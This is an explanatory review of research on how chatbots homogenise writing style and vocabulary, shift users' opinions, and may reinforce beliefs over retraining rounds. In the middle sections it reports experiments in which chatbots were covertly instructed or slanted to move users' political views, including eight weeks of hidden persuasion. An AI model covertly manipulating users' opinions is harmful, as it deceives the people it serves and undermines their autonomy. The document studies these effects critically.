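Many people write a draft themselves and then ask a chatbot to polish it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects style in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. The study covers more than 880,000 texts, but its main rewriting experiment used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote them under neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or improve its grammar.

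The researchers gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures such as how varied its vocabulary was and how far apart grammatically linked words were. Their main finding was that the variance of these scores across texts fell by 21% to 50% after rewriting. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical distance from the average fell by 11% to 29%.

The headline leaves out some weaker and contrary results. The paper gives full figures for two instructions, across twelve combinations of instruction, model and type of text. Variance fell significantly in ten of them. In the other two, it fell by a nonsignificant 16% when Gemini rephrased the Reddit stories and rose by 23% when Llama corrected the abstracts' grammar.

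Rewriting barely changed the texts' meaning, so this is evidence of convergence in style rather than ideas. Nobody intervened in the rewriting, and a writer who rejects half the changes would probably lose less individuality.

Rewriting also made it harder to infer an author's age, politics or personality. Some of this loss may have occurred because Sourati and colleagues trained their classifiers on the original texts and then applied them to rewritten ones. But the mistakes followed a pattern. For example, after rewriting, the classifiers more often labelled speeches by Republican members of Congress as Democrats'. This suggests the models moved texts towards a particular style instead of just removing personal quirks.

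### Whether public writing changed after ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues also looked for convergence in what people published. They followed the monthly variance of complexity scores from January 2018 in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 articles from the local news site Patch and 80,238 computer science abstracts. The Patch data end in November 2023 and the rest a year later. The researchers fitted this equation to each source:

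variance = a + b · time + c · (1 after ChatGPT's release, 0 before) + d · (time since release)

Here b is the trend before the release, c is any sudden jump at the release, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. They also used a detector to estimate the share of each month's texts that AI had written, and tested whether that share helped predict later variance.

| | Trend before release | Jump at release | Trend after release | AI share helped predict variance |
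|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | Falling | None detected | Falling faster | Yes |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Falling | Yes |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Large drop | Falling | No |

The paper's discussion and SCIMEX's press summary, *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), both describe a sharp drop in variance when ChatGPT appeared. Only the Patch articles showed this drop, and chatbots are a doubtful explanation for it. Reporters had little time to adopt ChatGPT before the drop, and the estimated share of AI text on Patch didn't predict the variance. A change in the site's contributors or editing could have caused the drop instead.

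The abstracts were already becoming more alike before ChatGPT. They then became alike nearly three times as fast, but ChatGPT also changed what computer scientists studied, and the mix of people submitting papers may have changed too. For Reddit, the prediction test used the previous twenty months of both series, so its statistical model had to estimate about 40 coefficients from about 60 months of data and can easily fit coincidences.

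The detector is another problem, because it classifies text as AI-written when another language model can easily predict it. If people began to write more predictably for reasons other than AI use, the estimated AI share could rise as the variance fell. Sourati and colleagues reply that the detector responds to how predictable texts are on average, whereas they measure how much texts differ in complexity. That makes a false link less likely but doesn't rule one out. The rewriting experiment makes chatbots a plausible cause of some of the decline, but the time series can't show how much.

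### From raters' choices to public language

Individual words are easier to trace than style. Since ChatGPT's release, words such as "delve" and "underscore" have become much more common in scientific writing. Ratings caused this increase only if every step in this table is true.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Chat models use certain words more than base models do | Tested, but not for each training stage |
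| Raters prefer texts with more of those words | Tested, with a weak result |
| Training on that preference causes the overuse | Inferred |
| People pick up words from chatbots | Tested over a few minutes |
| Chatbots have changed public language | Inferred, mainly from timing |

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested the first two steps. They had the base and chat versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. Per million words, the chat version used "underscore" 125 times and "nuanced" 51 times, while the base version used "underscore" 4 times and "nuanced" less than once. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause, but the chat version had also gone through fine-tuning, which could be the cause instead.

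To find out whether raters like the words that language models overuse, researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters. Participants chose between two abstracts that the chat version of Llama had written from the same keywords. The abstracts were about the same length, but one contained more of the overused words. After excluding nearly half the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the researchers had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

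This result is less secure than it looks. The main test treated every rating as independent, although each person gave up to twenty. A second analysis allowed for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts, but its reported significance comes from comparing the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. The figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is about 1.5 standard errors from an even split, a gap that chance could easily produce.

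If the preference is real, training could still magnify it. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both kinds of abstract equally often, the formula for the best model implies that a kind preferred 52.4% of the time would be produced 72% of the time. But this doesn't explain "nuanced", the word whose use increased most. When the abstract with more overused words contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, and suggest that the word may have stood out. If the people who rated answers for Llama felt the same way, training on their ratings would have reduced the word's use.

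The third step remains an inference because Juzek and Ward didn't train a model on their ratings. One test would be to train two copies of a fine-tuned model on human comparisons, but remove from one copy's data every pair in which the preferred answer contains more of these words. If ratings cause the overuse, that copy should use the words less than the other.

There is good evidence that people can pick up a chatbot's vocabulary. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The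 researchers had chosen the chatbot's words at random, so the chatbot caused the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts for weeks.

Evidence about public language comes from trends in word use. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1 mini continue news sentences and picked the twenty words in each language that the model most overused compared with the journalists. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the top twenty words became 15.1% more common in news text on average, while words that the model used about as often as people did became 4.5% less common. Use of the top twenty words rose in 26 languages, with a 71% increase in German, but fell by 30% in Japanese.

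The mix of news sites in the data changed from year to year, and Juzek couldn't correct for this. Some of the overused words had also been slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT. Even if chatbots caused the increase, it would be a shift in journalists' average word use rather than a convergence between them. If every journalist used "emphasize" 15% more often, the gap between those who use it often and those who use it rarely would grow slightly.

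News text also can't show whether journalists adopted the words or pasted them from a chatbot. Unscripted speech is better evidence. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found more of these words in talks at machine-learning conferences, but the speakers could have used a chatbot to prepare. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) therefore used 22.1 million words of conversation from science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Fourteen of twenty words typical of AI became more common, five of them significantly, while "crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. Synonyms for such words showed no overall change.

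Yakura and colleagues studied 824,634 podcast episodes. To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they used other words whose use had followed a similar path before its release. About a year and a half after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than expected. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 were more common than estimated. The pattern is hard to explain as ordinary language change, because it was strongest for the words most typical of ChatGPT and began around the time of its release. But it doesn't show that ratings made those words typical of ChatGPT.

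Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts, although "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected. By then people had begun to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI had made a newer model, GPT-4o, available for free. Speakers may have started to avoid the word, or come across it less often in chatbots' answers.

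## Whether a model's slant moves its users' opinions, and for how long

A chatbot can favour one side of an issue no matter who is asking. This slant could influence people even if the chatbot never flattered them. Because it pushes all users in the same direction, it would mainly shift their average opinion. Opinions would converge only if people who started far from the model's position moved more than those who started near it. Most experiments on slant report only averages, which can't show whether opinions converged.

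### Slanted writing suggestions

Some of the clearest effects come from writing assistants that researchers deliberately slanted. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that argued for one side, and both their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards that side.

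Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, extended this work in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, slanted in favour of the tests, and could accept them by pressing Tab. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

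On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's side than people who wrote alone. The autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift. About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted no suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. This last finding is less certain, because people chose whether to accept suggestions.

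In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had measured their attitudes weeks earlier. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic, and people who saw them moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group didn't.

Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, much as Rathje and colleagues' participants thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased. Telling people about the bias, whether beforehand or afterwards, didn't reduce the shift. Warnings may work better in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a general warning helped protect people who then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. Perhaps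 people find it easier to resist an argument in a chat than one they are partly writing themselves. They may adjust their attitudes to match what they wrote, or infer their attitudes from it, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues didn't design their experiments to test these explanations.

### Slant that nobody asked for

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o's default slant. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of student protests in 1968 calling for teaching about minority cultures. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which the researchers told to write as a historian and teacher. Other participants read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the summaries were factually accurate.

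Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), the average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's default ones, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. It was 3.67 after the liberal summaries and 3.36 after the conservative ones.

The default summaries had an effect of 0.10 points, about a fifth of the autocomplete effect. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the comparison group in Shu and colleagues' history experiment also read a summary, while the people who wrote alone in the autocomplete experiment read no arguments. The history experiment is closer to ordinary use, since people ask chatbots about history and nobody had told the model to take a side. The autocomplete result is better evidence of what a company could achieve by deliberately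 slanting a product.

Shu and colleagues also report results by political group, which give some idea of whether opinions converged. The liberal summaries moved liberals by 0.21 points, moderates by 0.18 and conservatives by 0.19, so the gaps between the groups hardly changed. The conservative summaries moved conservatives 0.17 points further to the right but had no detectable effect on liberals, which suggests that the gap between the two groups grew. The default summaries' effect was too small to detect within any one group.

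Default slant may have even less effect on familiar political issues. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Most participants first chatted with a model for three minutes. For each topic, the researchers picked some of the most liberal and most conservative models they had tested. Telling a model to argue for its side moved people's positions by about 10.6 percentage points more than letting it talk naturally. Without such instructions, the models had no detectable effect, and the result was precise enough to rule out any effect that the researchers had decided in advance would be large enough to matter.

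One possible reason is that most ordinary answers take no side. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. For each model, including the original ChatGPT, a panel of three AI judges rated between 64% and 81% of the answers as neutral. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model, but the judges often disagreed. Another possible reason is that people hold firmer views on gun control than on events from 1919.

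### Detail, tone and pushing back

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wording of an answer affects how far people follow it. In the study, 304 people rated factual claims and contested opinions before and after reading an AI's response. On the opinions, the response was equally likely to support or oppose the person's initial view, and agreement with the AI rose from 50% to 65%. Responses shifted people's views more when they had more facts, sources and statistics, and when their tone was plain rather than hedged. Emphatic certainty made people no more likely to change sides than hedging did.

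A shift of this size needn't make a population much more alike. Suppose people are evenly split on a statement and everyone reads a response in favour of it. If support rises to 65%, the chance that two randomly chosen people disagree falls only from 50% to about 45%. Participants gave their second rating right after reading the response, with their first still marked on the slider, so the experiment can't show whether the change lasted.

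Users can also influence the model. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, a 2026 conference paper, Jiang, Guo and colleagues studied 266 people. Some debated controversial topics with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, while a control group read a single opposing statement instead. The researchers told the chatbot to oppose each person's initial view, and gave one version personal details about the user.

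| Average change on a five-point scale | Person | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Read one opposing statement | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated a chatbot didn't change their opinions significantly more than those who read the statement, but the chatbots moved well towards their users' opinions. The paper concludes that personalisation amplified the changes on both sides. However, chance could easily explain the difference between 0.87 and 0.93, and it might also explain the difference between the two chatbots.

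The gap between person and chatbot roughly halved, but this doesn't show that users became more alike, because each may have drawn the chatbot towards their own side. The figures for people also count changes in either direction, so they don't show how many people moved towards the chatbot.

### Eight weeks with the same chatbot

All of these experiments measured opinions right after a single session. A small slant could matter more if its effects lasted and people encountered it repeatedly. The best evidence on this comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chat platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

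For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
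|---|---|---|
| Opinion shift, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Rise in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation, and its effect on support for the $1,500 payment wasn't statistically significant. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. One reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it do so, although the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings.

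Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who encountered the chatbot's arguments shifted by only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject.

The chatbot in this experiment argued against each person's own view, which should bring supporters and opponents of basic income closer together. A chatbot with a fixed slant would have pushed both groups the same way. Opponents moved 0.057 standard deviations towards basic income and supporters moved 0.022 away from it, so the gap narrowed by about 0.08. A fixed slant could also affect opinions on many subjects at once, while this experiment covered only one.

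A single conversation with a chatbot can shift opinions for weeks. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive or balanced about it. The positive version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of persuasive conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month.

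These figures give a rough idea of how repeated exposure might add up. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 0.10 points and 40% of any accumulated shift remains after a month. With one conversation a month, the total would level off at 0.10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.17 points. With one a week and the same rate of fading, it would level off at about 0.49. This is only an illustration, since people may respond less to an argument they have heard before, and other influences may push them back.

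There is still little direct evidence on repeated use. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (*Tailored to you*, 2026) had 992 people ask chatbots for advice every day for five days, but they studied how people sought advice, shared information and viewed AI, not their opinions on public issues.

### Where the slant comes from

If a model's default slant shifts its users' opinions, ratings contribute to that effect only if they created or strengthened the slant. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues raised the possibility that they did in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared models' answers with American opinion surveys. Models tuned with human feedback were closer than base models to the views of liberal, well-educated people.

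Newer comparisons show a similar difference. Aldahoul and colleagues gave questions from a large American election survey to base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The base models' answers were mostly near the political centre, while the chat versions' answers were close to those of people who call themselves strong Democrats. The chat versions' answers were also more consistently on one side than those of the base models, which mixed liberal and conservative positions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that chat versions were further left than base versions in three families of open models.

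Part of the difference may come from the difficulty of testing base models. Rozado (2025) points out in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that they often ignore instructions or write incoherent text, which could hide a slant. Suppose a base model gives liberal answers 80% of the time when it follows instructions, but picks at random between liberal and conservative answers on half the questions. It would give liberal answers 65% of the time overall. A chat version with the same leaning that always followed instructions would give them 80% of the time and look more liberal.

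Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment training, but their comparison covers both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. *Value Drifts* (2025) studied the two stages separately and found that fine-tuning largely established the values in a model's answers, while preference training changed them little. This is probably because most preferred and rejected answers in two preference datasets, the human-rated HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, took similar positions and differed mainly in style, such as length and tone.

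The text that models learn from may be slanted too. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of Olmo 3's training data.

| Olmo 3 training data | Left- or right-leaning documents | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Main text for the base model | 6.0% | 1.8 |
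| Fine-tuning examples | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| DPO data | 2.3% | 4.5 |

Political text was rarer in the later stages of training but more lopsided. Across three model families and eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated at 0.88 with those the models expressed, and the correlation was already present in most base models. This fits poorly with Aldahoul and colleagues' conclusion that the slant doesn't mainly come from the base model's training text. However, the correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the slant. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), which tested models on Supreme Court cases, found no significant correlation between the models' leanings and their post-training data.

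The figure for the DPO data is also hard to interpret, because left-leaning text in the pairs would push a model left only if the preferred answers were consistently further left than the rejected ones.

Preference training can create a leaning under those conditions. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options through the training of two Olmo models. In the Instruct model, whose preference pairs compared chat answers, the bias stayed flat through fine-tuning and jumped after DPO. In the Think model, whose pairs compared stronger and weaker reasoning, it stayed near the base model's level throughout. Human ratings could give a model political opinions if raters regularly chose between answers from opposite political sides and consistently favoured one side, but the pairs in HH-RLHF seldom offered that choice.

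## Whether models and users reinforce each other over successive rounds of training

Developers regularly retrain their models. If each version's answers shape the opinions of the people who rate the next one, a small majority among raters could grow with each round.

### An illustrative loop

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows what it would take for models and users to reinforce each other. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. Training squares the raters' odds, as the formula for the best model does when β is 0.5 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, so the trained model gives A 69% of the time. People then use the model, and their split moves a quarter of the way towards the model's, to about 62/38. The developer collects new ratings and trains again from the same reference model.

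| Round | Raters who prefer A | Model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 62% | 73% |
| 3 | 65% | 78% |
| 6 | 75% | 90% |
| 11 | 91% | 99% |

This steady drift requires both sharpening and influence. If the model didn't influence anyone, it would give A 69% of the time in every round. If training used an exponent of 1 instead of 2, the model would match the raters' 60/40 split and so wouldn't shift their opinions. The result also depends on starting every round from the same reference model. If each round started from the previous round's model instead, training would multiply the odds every time, and the model would become more lopsided even if nobody's opinion changed.

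Even without sharpening, chance can move opinion to one side. If only ten people rate in each round, seven might happen to prefer A, and a model that gives A 70% of the time would raise the share of people who prefer A to 62.5%. The next round might favour B, but these chance differences don't reliably cancel out, and after enough rounds either everyone prefers A or everyone prefers B. The process is very slow. With ten raters per round, the chance that two random people disagree takes about 110 rounds to halve on average, and with 10,000 raters about 110,000.

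Sharpening makes chance differences among early raters matter more. Suppose 51% of people prefer A, but only four of the first ten raters do. The model then gives A 31% of the time, support for A falls to 46%, and later rounds tend to push opinion further towards B. A second run could just as easily move towards A, much as different songs became hits in different music worlds.

The speed depends heavily on how far people move each round. A quarter of the way is a generous assumption, given that several experiments found little or no effect from chatbots' default slant. If people moved 2% of the way, raters would need about 125 rounds to reach 91%, instead of ten. Lowering β to 0.1 would only cut this to about 75 rounds.

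### One turn of the loop in the laboratory

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested both halves of such a loop, though not with chatbots or ratings. The researchers showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers, and it labelled sets "more sad" 65% of the time.

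Another 50 people judged new sets of faces and saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. Over six blocks of trials, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% to 61%. A separate group that saw other people's answers instead showed no significant drift. The classifier's answers were more biased than people's, but where participants believed the answers came from also mattered. Among people who saw the classifier's answers but believed they came from a person, the share reached only 55%.

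The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias towards "sad", it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it classified every set as sad. If nothing in the pictures helps to predict the label, always choosing the more common label produces the fewest errors. Preference training with a low β can similarly turn a slight majority into a near-certainty, although the mathematics differs.

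The loop could also improve people's judgment. In another task, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their errors when they estimated alone fell from 15.0 percentage points to 13.5.

The researchers didn't retrain the classifier on the answers of the people it had influenced, so nobody knows whether a second round would have added more bias. They also didn't test whether the bias lasted. The participants' own bias had faded with practice before they saw any AI answers, which suggests that people can correct such errors when nothing reinforces them.

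### Counting the same evidence twice

Many rounds of a loop are easier to study with mathematics. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use a model in which one language model and N − 1 users all estimate the same unknown quantity. At each step, every participant makes a new measurement with some random error. Users also see the language model's current belief, and it receives theirs, but users don't communicate with one another.

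A trust matrix records who listens to whom. With three users it looks like this:

| Listener | Trust in the model | Trust in user 1 | Trust in user 2 | Trust in user 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User 1 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 2 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User 3 | λ₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trust of 1 means taking another participant's stated confidence at face value, and trust of 0.1 means counting only a tenth of it. The number λ₁ stands for how strongly the model learns from its users' preferences. Confidence is measured as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a belief, and it changes as follows:

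user's next confidence = confidence from own measurements + λ₂ × model's confidence

model's next confidence = confidence from own measurements + λ₁ × sum of users' confidence

Users and models treat what they are told as independent evidence, even when it partly repeats their own views. Suppose Ana tells the model that she thinks rent control works. The model becomes a little more confident that it does, and its reply reflects this. She counts the reply as independent support, though it is partly based on her own opinion. She then reports greater confidence, and the model learns from that too.

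Each trip from the model to the users and back multiplies the recycled confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Confidence from real measurements only grows by a fixed amount per step. If the multiplier is above 1, the recycled part grows exponentially and soon swamps anything new that people observe. Qiu, He and colleagues prove that the group's beliefs converge on the truth with probability 1 if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater. (The theorem as printed refers to each person's private average, which always converges on the truth, but the proof concerns beliefs that combine private and shared information.)

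They describe this condition for lock-in as weak because, with 100 users and one model (N = 101), trust between the model and its users only has to exceed 0.1 in both directions. At exactly 0.1, the multiplier is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Lock-in means that one belief dominates a population and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it.

But a belief that never reaches the truth can still be very close to it. In the same equations, if trust is 0.2 in both directions, the multiplier is 4, well into the lock-in range. The group then settles on a value that typically misses the truth by less than a tenth of the error in a single measurement, because the errors of 100 people mostly cancel before their belief locks in. The result is more worrying if people share the same early errors or if the facts change later, because the group would then be far too confident to notice.

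The condition also becomes much harder to meet if trust falls as groups grow. Qiu, He and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people discount large groups, and that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the model averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier equals λ₂ however many users there are. Lock-in would then occur only if users gave the model's belief more weight than its stated confidence justified. Whether a real chatbot comes closer to adding or averaging its users' confidence is an open question.

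### A hundred simulated users

The same paper also tests the idea in a simulation where opinions are expressed in words instead of numbers. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and an authority they consulted. The authority could see the group's opinions, but the simulated people were told only that it was an expert. The simulation covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations.

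On each topic, the spread of opinion fell sharply and the group ended up at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5. After 200 rounds, almost everyone was near 0.9.

The instructions made some of this likely, because they required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex, which discouraged them from settling in the middle. The simulated people also received no new evidence. The same model played every part, so the groups may have drifted towards the model's default opinions, which would happen even without feedback from the group. A comparison with an authority that couldn't see the group's opinions would help separate this drift from the effect of feedback.

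### Real conversations around model updates

Qiu, He and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, through a website other than ChatGPT's own. They reasoned that if new versions learn from what people have recently said and repeat it to them, the variety of people's messages should start to fall faster when a new version is released.

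They used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, such as "climate change", and sorted them into a tree in which related concepts share a branch. Their main measure covers only the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. It takes random pairs of concepts from people's messages and finds the smallest branch that contains both:

diversity = 1 − log(average of T / B) / log T

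Here T is the size of the whole tree and B is the size of that branch. The score is 1 if the concepts have nothing in common and 0 if they are all identical. The score would be 0.5 if every pair met in a branch of about 2,300 concepts.

The researchers compared the trend just before each switch to a new version with the trend just after it. Other influences usually change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend at the switch would be evidence that the new version had an effect.

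| Test on the main measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trend over the year, GPT-4 conversations | Falling |
| Trend over the year, GPT-3.5 conversations | Rising |
| Change in trend at three version switches | Downward each time |
| Change per update among the most active 1% of users | Downward, but not significant (p = 0.07) |

The downward bends support the hypothesis, but they depend partly on the measure. For the last GPT-3.5 switch, four of the six measures showed no significant drop, and one of those four pointed upwards. Among the most active users, all six measures fell with each update after adjustment for time, language and other differences, but only two fell significantly. Those two fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation per update, if they are in standard deviations, as the reported variances suggest. Among less active users, variety tended to rise with use, perhaps because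 people who stayed found new uses for the chatbot.

Changes in who used the website, or why, could explain some of the bends. A new version might attract different people, and some users may have moved routine work from one model to the other. The site also had no GPT-4 data for about four months. Comparing the same users over time deals with some of these problems, but the results are weaker. Qiu, He and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

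Even if the new versions caused the drops, that wouldn't show that models and users reinforce each other. People respond to the answers they get, so a version with narrower answers would narrow the conversation whether or not it had learned from earlier users. The measure also tracks the subjects people bring up, not their opinions, so two people who argue opposite sides of abortion with a chatbot would count as similar.

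### When the model learns more from the majority

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* treats all users alike. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, divide them into a majority and a minority who mostly talk among themselves. Everyone starts with one independent clue about the truth, then repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of other people's beliefs and an AI system's output. The system updates according to

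next output = s × current output + (1 − s) × weighted average of people's beliefs

where s is between 0 and 1, and a low s means fast updating.

The majority has too much influence even without AI. If it is twice as large as the minority, it holds two-thirds of the clues. But if people are also ten times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, the majority's clues get 78% of the influence on the final consensus. An AI system that learns from these beliefs can make the imbalance worse. With a majority of this size, the imbalance always gets worse if the majority supplies more than 80% of the weight in the system's training, and the damage grows as the groups become more separate.

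Giving the minority extra weight can help, but the right amount depends on how separate the groups are and how much each relies on AI, and developers don't know either exactly. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that if the system updates slowly enough, some weights improve the consensus across the whole range of conditions they consider. If it updates too fast, practically none do, because it keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced.

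That test is demanding because the range has to include very segregated societies and the weights must help at every level of reliance on AI. Failing it therefore doesn't mean that a fast-updating system would usually do harm. The model also can't show that AI makes people more alike, because everyone in it eventually reaches the same belief with or without AI. It shows how a system can change which belief that is. People in the model receive no new evidence after the start, and it doesn't include the way preference training sharpens a majority.

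### Knowledge collapse and model collapse

A population can also lose rare ideas without any ratings. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, starts from language models' tendency to produce text near the centre of what they learned. In one of his examples, reported by The Decoder, someone asks what causes inflation and a model answers "monetary policy", which isn't made up but leaves out other explanations.

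In Peterson's simulation, the truth is a bell-shaped distribution with rare ideas in its tails. Simulated people decide whether looking beyond cheap AI content is worth the cost, and what they find adds to public knowledge, which the simulation estimates from the 100 most recent contributions. When AI content was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount. That figure comes from assumed costs and payoffs, not from observations of real people.

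Accurate AI could cause a different kind of loss by eroding the general knowledge people share. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) assume that people who work something out for themselves also add a little to this knowledge. For example, a programmer who solves a problem might post the solution on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where activity has fallen as programmers have turned to AI. Good personal advice from AI makes this effort less worthwhile. In the paper's model, if the advice is accurate enough and people readily reduce their effort, shared general knowledge eventually falls to zero, even though each person's decision to rely on AI was sensible at the time.

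The collapse in Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model depends on how much less effort people make when AI improves. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that their paper doesn't measure this. It also argues that their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge is increasingly hard to defend. In an extension where AI produces some new knowledge, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that the collapse is no longer total.

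Model collapse is a separate problem from models and users reinforcing each other. It occurs when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. Each generation learns from a sample of the previous one's output, so rare material can disappear and errors can build up. This requires neither ratings nor any change in people's beliefs. Users' opinions could also converge without model collapse, even if the model learned only from text that people wrote.

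Developers can limit model collapse by keeping enough human writing in the training data, but this doesn't help if the people writing it have adopted the model's ideas. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them in their own words. An AI-text detector would have no reason to flag the article, but the list of films would still come from ChatGPT.

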